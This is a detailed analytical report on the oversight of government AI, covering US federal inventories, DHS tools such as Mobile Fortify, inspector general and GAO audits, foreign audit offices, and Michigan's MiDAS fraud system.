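*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memoranda practice by practice. The later memorandum kept most of the practices but no longer required agencies to offer people a way to opt out of rights-impacting AI or to publish a plain-language notice about each system. It also added an exemption for pilots.

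### What the 2025 inventory contains

Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in the government-wide inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses. Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for AI that is presumed high-impact under the 2025 memorandum but that the agency judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

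Uses in the riskiest categories fell from 16.5% of the total in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, though their number grew from 351 to 445. Part of the fall comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from reporting 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) tried to track individual tools from one year to the next by agency and name. Of the 351 uses that agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label, 32 lost it, and about 144 had no match. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight other uses gained such a label. Some agencies do not give each use a permanent identifier, so an outsider often can't tell whether a missing tool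 was renamed or is gone.

On 15 April 2026, twelve days after the deadline, Brookings also reported that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory "lack some required information about risk mitigation measures in place". A use with one blank field counts the same as a use with nothing filled in, and an agency may have tested a tool without reporting it, so the figure does not measure how many uses lacked safeguards. Several agencies completed their entries around the deadline. Veterans Affairs had nearly half of all high-impact uses, so if Brookings took its data before that department's update, the figure may have dropped considerably soon afterwards.

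### The "principal basis" test

The minimum practices apply only if a system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety. The 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI already included this phrase. As Just Security points out, "a" principal basis need only be an important factor, and a decision can have several.

Under the 2025 memorandum, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the presence of a reviewer should not settle whether it is high-impact. An output can be a principal basis for a decision even when an officer makes that decision. For example, a caseworker who makes every decision may still refuse nearly every claim with a high score. Yet agencies often reason that an output is not a principal basis because an officer looks at it, considers other information and makes the decision.

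Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades that Brookings found by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow".

An agency could measure how much a tool's output changes decisions. Suppose a benefits system flags claims that score 70 or more. If caseworkers refuse 6% of claims that score 69 and 35% of those that score 70, the flag is causing refusals, because the two groups should otherwise be almost identical. Stevenson and Doleac used the same kind of comparison to show that Virginia's judges responded to a risk score. DHS's published justifications describe what a tool is for and who checks it, but give little information about how much it changes decisions.

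In comments to FedScoop, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would be much easier to answer, but it would bring in many minor tools, including ordinary search functions. Canada's directive is similarly broad, but its safeguards depend on a tool's impact level. The US rule has a single threshold, so a tool that falls just below it needs none of the seven practices.

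The minimum practices include human oversight and training for the staff who operate the system. An agency that cites human review as the reason a tool is not high-impact therefore does not have to train those reviewers or test the tool under these practices.

### ELITE and the surveillance towers

DHS relies heavily on this exclusion and accounts for about two fifths of the 110 such exclusions across the government. In its January 2026 inventory, it classed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact, and put 46 in the "presumed but determined not" category, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Many of the 46 belong to CBP and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people.

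One of them is Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), made by the data company Palantir. It uses generative AI to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. DHS says the tool is not high-impact because "its outputs are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. DHS also says officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

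This argument has some force because an address does not establish whether someone can be deported, but it helps determine which home officers visit. If ELITE correctly copies an address from a five-year-old arrest record and an officer checks it against the same record, the lead passes review even if another family now lives there. Testing before deployment could measure how often this happens, but under DHS's classification, the memorandum does not require it.

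CBP's autonomous surveillance towers raise the same problem. Their software scans the border for moving objects and alerts agents when it classifies one as likely to be a person. DHS said in its 2024 public inventory that the system did not affect rights because an agent reviews the output. It now says that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, responds that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where agents go.

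Froude, a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, is persuasive about the towers, since agents are unlikely to check places where the system raised no alert. Froude also calls it a myth that people can review an AI output without being influenced by it, but reviewers who are influenced can still catch errors. Child protection workers in Allegheny County saw wrong scores and still corrected some of them because they had other records to check. Border agents can likewise recognize a false alarm when they arrive at the scene, but they have no alert to review when the software misses something.

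### Mobile Fortify

ICE and CBP agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An agent captures a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app sends the images to CBP's matching systems. These systems compare the images with hundreds of millions of biometric records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. CBP had previously used such technology mainly at ports of entry. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 from leaked emails, including one with instructions for ICE officers to use it on people whose identity they did not know.

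ICE had started using the app on 20 May 2025, nearly seven weeks after OMB issued the new memorandum. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants Was Deployed Without Required Privacy* notes that the memorandum calls for an AI impact assessment before deployment. Agencies had a year to comply, and ICE could cite that, but a grace period makes much more sense for tools already in use than for one launched after the rule.

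The agencies also did not write a separate privacy assessment for the app. A coalition letter from EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, cites an internal analysis that found one was required. Privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", relying partly on an assessment of an older enforcement database.

DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact in January 2026, so the "principal basis" test did not exempt it. ICE's entry showed four unfinished safeguards after eight months of use:

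- ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had not yet identified the app's potential effects.
- It had not finished the monitoring that would reveal privacy or civil liberties violations.
- It had no fail-safe to reduce the risk of significant harm.
- It had no appeal process for people who wanted to contest a result.

CBP, which had its own entry for the same app, reported that its monitoring was already sufficient. MeriTalk reported that ICE also said it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app, which left any testing to CBP or the vendor, NEC. Results from a port of entry may not carry over to the street, where the light is worse and people may be moving or facing away from the camera.

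The April deadline passed without a public update from DHS, and the app stayed in use. An update dated 12 June and posted in July still lists the app as deployed and high-impact. EconoTimes reports that ICE now answers the monitoring question with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gives no monitoring results or accuracy rate. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. Neither article reports whether ICE had finished the impact assessment, the fail-safe or the appeal process, so they do not establish that the app complied, even three months late.

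DHS may also be extending this kind of technology to local police. A department document outlines plans to give them facial recognition that federal immigration agents use, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026), though this may be a different app.

The missing accuracy rate matters because the safeguard in the field is an agent checking a possible match, and Australian passport officers often got a similar task wrong even at a desk. Mobile Fortify may present its results differently and match people much more accurately, but without error rates nobody outside the agencies can estimate how many people it misidentifies. The appeal process is also urgent, because anyone agents wrongly detain needs a correction within hours.

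### What agencies did around the deadline

After 3 April, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results.

| Agency | What it did or reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
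| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any non-compliant use, but named none |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses, but named none |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabelled two Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records management tool as not high-impact |
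| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update when FedScoop reported |

Veterans Affairs did the most visible work. Its 90 deployed uses include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast examinations. But completed fields can still give little detail. Friedler told FedScoop later in April that the department's 2025 inventory described its precautions in less detail than the 2024 one had, which left her less confident in those precautions.

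Some tools with unfinished safeguards stayed in use after the deadline. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. As the rule is written, the EPA should have stopped using it or obtained a waiver.

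DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days when FedScoop published its report. The shutdown may explain some of the delay, but agencies had known the deadline for a year and most of the minimum practices since 2024.

### Homeland Security's July update

The July update changed the status of many DHS tools. These are the main changes FedScoop found among uses that DHS classed as high-impact before or after the update.

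| Tool | Change | Explanation or safeguard information |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired | No official reason reported |
| Résumé screening (ICE) | Retired | No official reason reported |
| FLIR 280 HD (Coast Guard) | Retired | No official reason reported |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | No longer high-impact | No reason; DHS deleted the completed safeguard fields |
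| Consular Consolidated Database (Citizenship and Immigration Services) | No longer high-impact | DHS calls it an advanced search function |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Moved back to a pilot | No reason; DHS deleted the safeguard fields |
| Answer Engine (Transportation Security Administration) | Became high-impact | Safeguard fields added; appeals "not applicable" |

The deleted fields make it harder to judge whether a new label is right. CBP had described its safeguards for the traveller identity tool, so readers lost information about work the agency may well have done. Less information was lost for the licence plate tool, because its fields had all read "in-progress", but ICE had been using that tool since September 2025. Pilots are exempt only if they are limited in scale and duration, and agencies should still apply the practices where they can. Without an explanation,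 nobody outside ICE can tell whether the agency cut back the tool's use or just changed its status.

Some of the changes made the inventory more accurate. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the January version had listed it as not yet deployed. The new entry lists the vendor, the risks and the precautions. DHS had said in its 2024 inventory that an ICE translation tool then in development did not affect rights. If this is the same tool, DHS now classifies it more strictly.

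The Hurricane Score is the best candidate for a risky tool that the rule removed. ICE had used it since February 2019 on people it was monitoring in the community while their immigration cases continued. It estimated each person's risk of absconding on a scale of one to five, and Just Security reports that higher scores led to more intensive case management. A score that was too high could therefore subject someone to closer supervision than necessary.

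The 2024 rules prompted, or at least coincided with, a closer look at the score. Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, found that ICE was not testing it enough for bias. Further tests showed no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. This is one of the few cases in which the public record connects a review to a change in an agency's practice, but ICE changed only its testing and kept using the score.

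ICE retired the score at some point between January and July 2026. Wirtschafter guessed that the score had not helped in the way ICE intended. People may not face less supervision now, because ICE may have replaced the score with officers' own judgement or another tool. Colorado's social workers seem to have made better decisions with a score than without one, so removing a score does not necessarily reduce harm.

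### Why waivers are rare

Most agencies' April inventories did not mention waivers, and FedScoop describes only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department also classed the tool as not high-impact, which should have made the waiver unnecessary.

Agencies have little reason to request waivers when they can more easily classify a tool as not high-impact, which exempts it from all the practices at once. A waiver applies to a specific practice, and the agency's chief AI officer has to track it and report it to OMB. The small number of waivers is therefore weak evidence that agencies are complying.

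Waivers could become more common at DHS. A directive in force since September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. The waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so it cannot by itself cancel the OMB practices, although OMB's rules already allow the same official to waive those.

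OMB's 2025 memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so people affected by a tool have little power to enforce the rule. Someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies may have other legal claims, but would probably struggle to sue ICE simply for missing the April deadline. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the public version of the inventory, and the department's inspector general found uses missing from it.

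### Removed tools or changed labels

Tom Bowman, whose comments on the July update are mostly critical, called the Answer Engine's new label proof that reclassification can work. The wider record partly supports both the view that the rule removed risky tools and the view that agencies mainly changed labels. The high-impact uses identified by name as retired are the three at DHS and the State Department's pilot, and Veterans Affairs may have retired up to four more. But Energy, the EPA and DHS removed the high-impact label from at least five uses, and ICE moved another back to a pilot.

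The four named retirements and the four at Veterans Affairs come to less than 2% of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory. Agencies regularly retire AI tools without any deadline, and they had already retired about 9% of all the uses in that inventory. The comparison is rough because the periods and kinds of tool differ, but it gives no sign that retirements were unusually common.

Nobody has shown that any of these retirements resulted from the rule. Labor and NASA provide the strongest evidence, since both say they acted on non-compliant uses, but they don't name the tools, so outsiders can't check what the tools did or whether anyone was using them. Some retirements had other apparent causes. DHS was dropping Fivecast ONYX in 2025 for budget reasons, according to Just Security, and ICE retired its résumé screener amid scrutiny of how it was recruiting and vetting new staff.

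Some retirements could increase harm. The Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD detected people in distress in the water. If it worked well, rescuers may now miss someone they would have found with it, but if it often failed and crews relied on it too much, retiring it may have reduced harm. The inventory does not include the test results needed to tell which is true.

Energy may have corrected an earlier mistake by relabelling Copilot, a general office assistant that probably does not decide anyone's rights at a national laboratory. CBP's relabelling of its traveller identity tool is much harder to assess because CBP gave no reason. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

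The rule may also have reduced harm in ways the inventory doesn't record. For instance, officials could have dropped a risky proposal before it became an entry, or improved a tool while completing the 90 forms at Veterans Affairs. Agencies could test this with information they already hold. They could compare the 32 uses that lost their label between 2024 and 2025 with the 175 that kept it, though the comparison would be imperfect because the agencies chose which uses to downgrade. If complaints and reversed decisions rose among the 32 but not among the 175, that would suggest the practices had been preventing harm. Agencies would have to keep counting errors for the downgraded tools, which the memorandum's monitoring requirement no longer covers.

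## What inspectors general and national auditors found

Agencies fill in their own inventory entries, so readers have to trust that an agency tested a tool, but auditors can ask to see the test. Every large US department has an inspector general, an independent watchdog that investigates the department from within. Congress has an auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which covers the whole federal government. The Netherlands and Australia have national audit offices, and UK parliamentary committees question ministers and officials in public.

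### How an audit works

Auditors usually read an agency's policies and records, interview its staff and examine a few systems closely. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the auditors selected 13 AI purchases at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the purchases for variety rather than at random, so the findings don't show how common any problem is across the government. They found that the agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases and recommended that all four change their policies, and the agencies agreed.

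An agency that agrees with a recommendation then sends the auditors evidence of what it has done, and they either close the recommendation or leave it open. Auditors can't order an agency to act, but they can ask the legislature to do so. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Defense Department, recommends that Congress consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

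Most of these audits produce evidence about how agencies manage AI tools. They can show that a test report is missing or that nobody monitors a tool, but they seldom show how many people the tool harmed, because auditors rarely run the system themselves or re-examine the decisions it influenced.

### Chatbots that draft clinical notes

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and allows them to enter patient information. A clinician can paste in details of a visit and ask for a draft note or a summary. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) interviewed officials and read internal documents between October 2025 and February 2026, and published its findings in June 2026 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

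The department had no way to measure how much clinicians used the chatbots. The inspectors instead examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other through an internal app. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries.

VA had not classed either chatbot as high-impact, so it did not apply the minimum practices to them. It had given that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note, and applied the corresponding safeguards. VA therefore had to test the scribe before use but not the chatbots, although clinicians could use either to draft similar notes. Officials told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text.

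Leaving responsibility with the user makes the clinician's own checking the main safeguard. VA OIG cites an outside study of AI-drafted clinical notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.5%. The study rated 44% of the fabrications as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. If the 1.5% is a share of sentences, there would be about one major fabrication in every three 50-sentence notes. The passport studies suggest that people are prone to miss errors when nearly everything else they check is correct.

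The inspectors searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. They did not measure the error rate. The lack of reports mentioning AI is very weak evidence that the chatbots are safe, because the system had no category for AI and staff may file an incident under what happened to the patient without recording that a chatbot wrote the note. VA also can't identify notes written with AI afterwards, so it can't check them for a pattern.

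The department could measure how well clinicians check the chatbots' drafts by keeping those drafts and comparing them with the notes that clinicians sign. At the cited error rate, 300 notes of 50 sentences each would contain about 100 major fabrications, enough to estimate the share that clinicians catch to within about ten percentage points.

In January 2026, VA OIG sent the department an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Before the full report came out, VA gave its National Center for Patient Safety a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The center had asked for that category in 2025 but didn't get a decision. The audit seems to have helped staff who had already seen the problem but lacked the influence to get it fixed.

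The June report recommended that the department define which clinical uses it permits, evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for high-impact tools to cover the chatbots, and monitor AI risks through its patient safety programs. VA accepted the first recommendation "in principle" and the other two fully. VA OIG still listed all three as open in July 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) gives April 2027 as the target date for all three, and reports that the official who signed the department's response resigned in July. The recommendation about safeguards is weak, because VA could satisfy it by evaluating them and deciding to change nothing.

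The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They said this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions, and that they had checked its output against the originals. That judgement is probably right for an office summarising its own interviews. But Homeland Security gives similar reasoning for many of its tools, and the inspectors did not report how many mistakes they found either.

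### Missing test records at the tax service

In September 2026 the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported on how the agency checks the data behind its high-impact AI. According to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), one of five AI use cases had documents describing its testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents.

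IRS managers said they had checked the data in every case but had not made it a priority to write the checks down. That may well be true, but neither the inspectors nor a later manager can tell whether an unrecorded check was any good. The sample was also only five cases. Even if the inspectors had picked them at random, the share of all such cases without documents could be anywhere from below 30% to nearly 100%.

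The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures for checking data and said it had already done so. It also said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses "as of November 2026", seven months after the deadline for agencies to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply. At least some of these systems were therefore apparently running without a finished assessment, although IRS policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses.

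Auditors can also see systems that the public can't. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, and 65 of them, more than half, were exempt from the public inventory because they were too sensitive or were research projects. GAO made eight recommendations, including better quality checks on inventory entries, and the IRS accepted them all, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*.

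An earlier report from the tax inspector general, published in May 2025, came closer to measuring harm because it covered what happened to taxpayers. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the report found that a high percentage of the examinations selected by IRS models ended with no change to the tax owed. Taxpayers in these cases had spent time, and perhaps paid an accountant, to show that their returns were right. Some needless examinations are unavoidable, and the percentage would be more informative if compared with the figure for returns that staff picked without a model. The inspectors recommended that the IRS use these results when it selects cases with AI.

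In June 2026, the same office recommended that the IRS develop a way to measure the accuracy of its debt collection chatbots (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*). Taxpayers may never learn that a chatbot gave them a wrong answer about a debt, so complaints are probably a poor substitute for testing.

### A fraud model outside the inventory

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventories from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. That inventory listed seven uses, all at an early stage.

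Six months later, the agency's inspector general described a pilot that was not on the list. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the pilot's model looks for fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The inspector general believed the pilot met the definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent.

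OMB presumes that AI used to detect benefits fraud is high-impact. A false flag could lead to an investigation of an honest business owner, which is the kind of harm the minimum practices are meant to prevent, though managers could argue that a business loan is not a benefit or that an investigator decides what to do about each flag. At both the SBA and Veterans Affairs, inspectors with access to officials and internal information thought the agency should have labeled a tool high-impact but hadn't. These two cases support the suspicion that agencies apply the label too narrowly, but they don't show how common this is.

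The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which included a process for identifying high-impact uses and a working AI governance board. The inspector general described the recommendations as "resolved", meaning that the two sides have agreed on what the agency will do, but they stay open until the agency sends proof that it has done it. The agreement does not settle whether the fraud model is high-impact.

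### Twenty recommendations to Homeland Security

The Homeland Security inspector general examined the department's AI governance in January 2025. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspectors credited the department with appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but found 20 areas that needed improvement. Officials accepted all the findings.

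Some of the gaps were in the offices that are supposed to protect the public. According to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, the privacy office had no formal process for prioritising privacy reviews or checking that they were completed. An internal review in 2024 had found that several were incomplete, including some of generative AI tools. The civil rights office had drafted a framework for assessing AI risks but not finalised it. Both offices were short of resources.

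The inspectors also found that the department had little evidence that its AI complied with federal requirements, because it had no formal process for checking what its agencies reported. An inventory entry that lists monitoring as sufficient may therefore reflect a careful review or just one official's opinion.

Less than four months after this audit, immigration agents began using the Mobile Fortify app without a separate privacy assessment, even though the department had agreed with the audit's recommendations. GAO had already recommended in September 2023 that ICE regularly check whether staff who use facial recognition in criminal investigations had completed their training, according to Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance*. Without such checks, an agency can't know whether its human reviewers have completed the training they need to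 do the job.

### What became of GAO's 35 recommendations

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) reviewed how civilian agencies were following the early federal rules on AI. It found that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI uses had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. Two had listed things they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

Nineteen months later, agencies had implemented four of them, or 11%, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

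| Agency | What GAO recommended | How the agency met it |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Publish a plan for its AI policy guidance | The president's 2023 executive order contained one |
| Office of Personnel Management | List job rotation programs that could spread AI skills | A memorandum in February 2024 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Report on how to use those programs | The same memorandum |
| Department of Transportation | Plan how to follow OMB guidance on regulating AI | It sent the plan to OMB |

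All four recommendations called for a document, and none required an agency to test or change a system. OMB disagreed with the recommendation to it, and GAO closed that recommendation in July 2024 because the executive order satisfied it. President Trump rescinded the order six months later, so the recommendation's closed status does not show that the requirement is still in force.

Agencies may have done some work on the other 31 recommendations. Homeland Security sent GAO a new inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained. Harris (2025) told Congress in *Veterans Affairs* that the department had still not fixed its inventory by September 2025. Its list had meanwhile grown from 40 uses to 229, and by then it was also working under new OMB rules. GAO's status notes can lag behind events, so 11% probably slightly understates what agencies had done, but that is still low for recommendations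 that mostly asked for better lists and plans.

### Dutch audits of individual algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit began with a general study, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), which recommended concrete quality requirements and continuous monitoring. It also reported that it had been able to analyse every algorithm it audited and that none was a "black box", so officials could not blame the technology for a lack of oversight, at least for those systems.

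The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed nine algorithms at nine organisations, chosen through a risk analysis. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors developed one with government organisations and assessed each algorithm against it. The requirements cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Some of the algorithms were simple, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address. Others partly automated decisions such as whether to award housing benefit.

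In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit found problems in the six that included weak control over how an algorithm performed, a risk of bias and poor protection against unauthorised access. The auditors had looked for riskier systems, so the failure rate across the Dutch government is probably lower than two thirds. The failures show that organisations lacked adequate controls, but not that their algorithms had harmed anyone.

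This method is more informative than checking an inventory because it identifies a specific problem for a specific organisation to fix. The auditors also noted that after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more work to do by hand and received fewer warnings about possible misuse. They did not measure whether applicants were better or worse off.

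The audit office later surveyed AI use in central government, as reported in DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half, and only about 5% of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. The survey covered far more systems than the 2022 audit, but it relied on the organisations' own reports, so it could not show whether the assessed systems were any safer.

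### Ethics assessments at Australia's tax office

In February 2025, Australia's National Audit Office reported a similar gap in the Australian Taxation Office's use of AI. The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024, and 74% of them did not have a completed data ethics assessment. The auditors judged its arrangements only partly effective, and the tax office accepted all seven of their recommendations.

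Only about 11 of the tax office's 43 models had a data ethics assessment, its nearest equivalent to an algorithmic impact assessment, so any benefit to taxpayers was limited to those models. The unassessed models also provide a rare comparison group. The tax office could check whether taxpayers successfully dispute fewer decisions involving the 11 assessed models than the other 32. This would not require a new experiment, but the result would be only suggestive, because so few models were assessed and staff may have assessed the riskiest ones first.

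### Britain's welfare department and the "final decision"

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. An advance is a loan for people who need money before their first benefit payment, which usually arrives after five weeks. The model refers suspicious requests to staff, who decide whether to pay.

In February 2024 the department analysed whether the model treated groups of claimants fairly. It released a redacted version of the analysis later that year after a freedom of information request. The analysis found statistically significant disparities in outcomes by characteristics such as age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It withheld which groups the model referred too often, saying the details could help fraudsters.

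The department concluded that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a member of staff always makes the final decision. But a final human decision does not by itself remove a disparity. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 honest applicants, and the model wrongly refers 60 people from one group and 30 from the other. If staff correctly clear 80% of those referred from each group, they still wrongly refuse 12 people in the first group and six in the second, so honest applicants in the first group remain twice as likely to be refused.

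To make the outcomes equal, staff would have to clear 90% of the wrongful referrals in the first group but only 80% in the second. They would need to know which group the model disadvantages, and the department would need evidence that they correct for it. Even then, all 90 people would have waited for a review. A delay of several days harms someone who has asked for an advance because they have no money for food, and the final decision can't undo that harm.

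The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has repeatedly pressed the department to report how its models affect vulnerable claimants. This pressure matters because the department chose what to test and what to publish. The committee also criticised the slow growth of the UK's public register of algorithmic tools, which had only 33 records in January 2025.

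*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), by another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, looks at AI more broadly and draws on ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Witnesses described prisoner-profiling systems that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, which makes it hard to seek a remedy. It called for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator with strong sanctions, and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

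Testimony of this kind can reveal harms that agencies don't record, but it can't show how common they are. The committee's argument for a regulator is stronger, because auditors and committees can only make recommendations. Police can return to a less accurate setting when no outside body is ready to stop them, as the facial recognition case showed.

### Which audits led to fixes

The US audits led mostly to new paperwork and responsibilities. The IRS says it has adopted procedures for checking data, and Veterans Affairs (VA) put a patient safety representative on a committee. These changes could prevent harm later. For example, an AI category in the safety reports would let VA count chatbot errors for the first time. But none of these audits led to a documented change in how a system treated people or in how often reviewers caught its errors.

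Tests have a better record, though the examples come from outside the audit offices. After Amsterdam measured who its welfare model wrongly flagged, developers retrained the model, and the city cancelled it when a live pilot went badly. After a laboratory measured false matches in police searches, police chiefs raised the threshold for a month. Officials can use a measured error rate to see what to fix, and others can use it to check whether they fixed it, while an agency can answer a finding about missing documents by writing the documents. Testing is not always enough, however. The British welfare department's test found disparities, and the department relied on human review to justify carrying on.

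This comparison is rough because few tests have been published, and the best-known ones may be those that found serious problems. Unlike tests, audits of records can find systems nobody has assessed or listed, such as the SBA's fraud model. An audit office could use a survey to find those systems and then test a few of them.

Auditors are well placed to do this because they can ask for closed case files. The SBA's inspector general could ask experienced investigators to re-examine a sample of flagged and unflagged loans without seeing the flags, which would give error rates for both the model and the staff. The inspector general's office could then contact the wrongly flagged borrowers and ask how the flag affected them.

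## Public inquiries and court cases on systems that caused harm

Courts and public inquiries re-examine the decisions that a system influenced, which auditors seldom do. They usually do this after the damage has become too large to ignore. Because they can demand internal emails and question officials under oath, their records often show how people missed an error they could have caught.

Inquiries and court cases can't show how often human review fails, because an error that a reviewer catches rarely becomes a case. Suppose detectives check 100 false face matches and drop 95 of them. The other five lead to innocent people going to jail, and two of those people sue. Both lawsuits involve a missed error, even though the detectives caught 95% of the errors. Such cases are better evidence of why reviewers miss errors than of how often they do.

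### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud. It compared the income claimants reported with the wages employers reported, and treated some mismatches as fraud. It issued many of these findings without human involvement. The agency then demanded the money back and could add penalties, which state law set at 400%, according to the Associated Press (2017). Government Technology reported that the system also reopened old claims, some from as far back as 2007.

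Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and she did not learn what the mismatch was until the end.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its findings were wrong, comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 findings the computer had made alone, according to a Guardian report republished by the AI Incident Database. The final figure was lower, and the table uses the complete results from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which cover people who had not appealed.

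| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

A reversal means that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. In most of these cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended to cheat. Comparing wage records can't establish intent, so an investigator could have helped a great deal in determining it.

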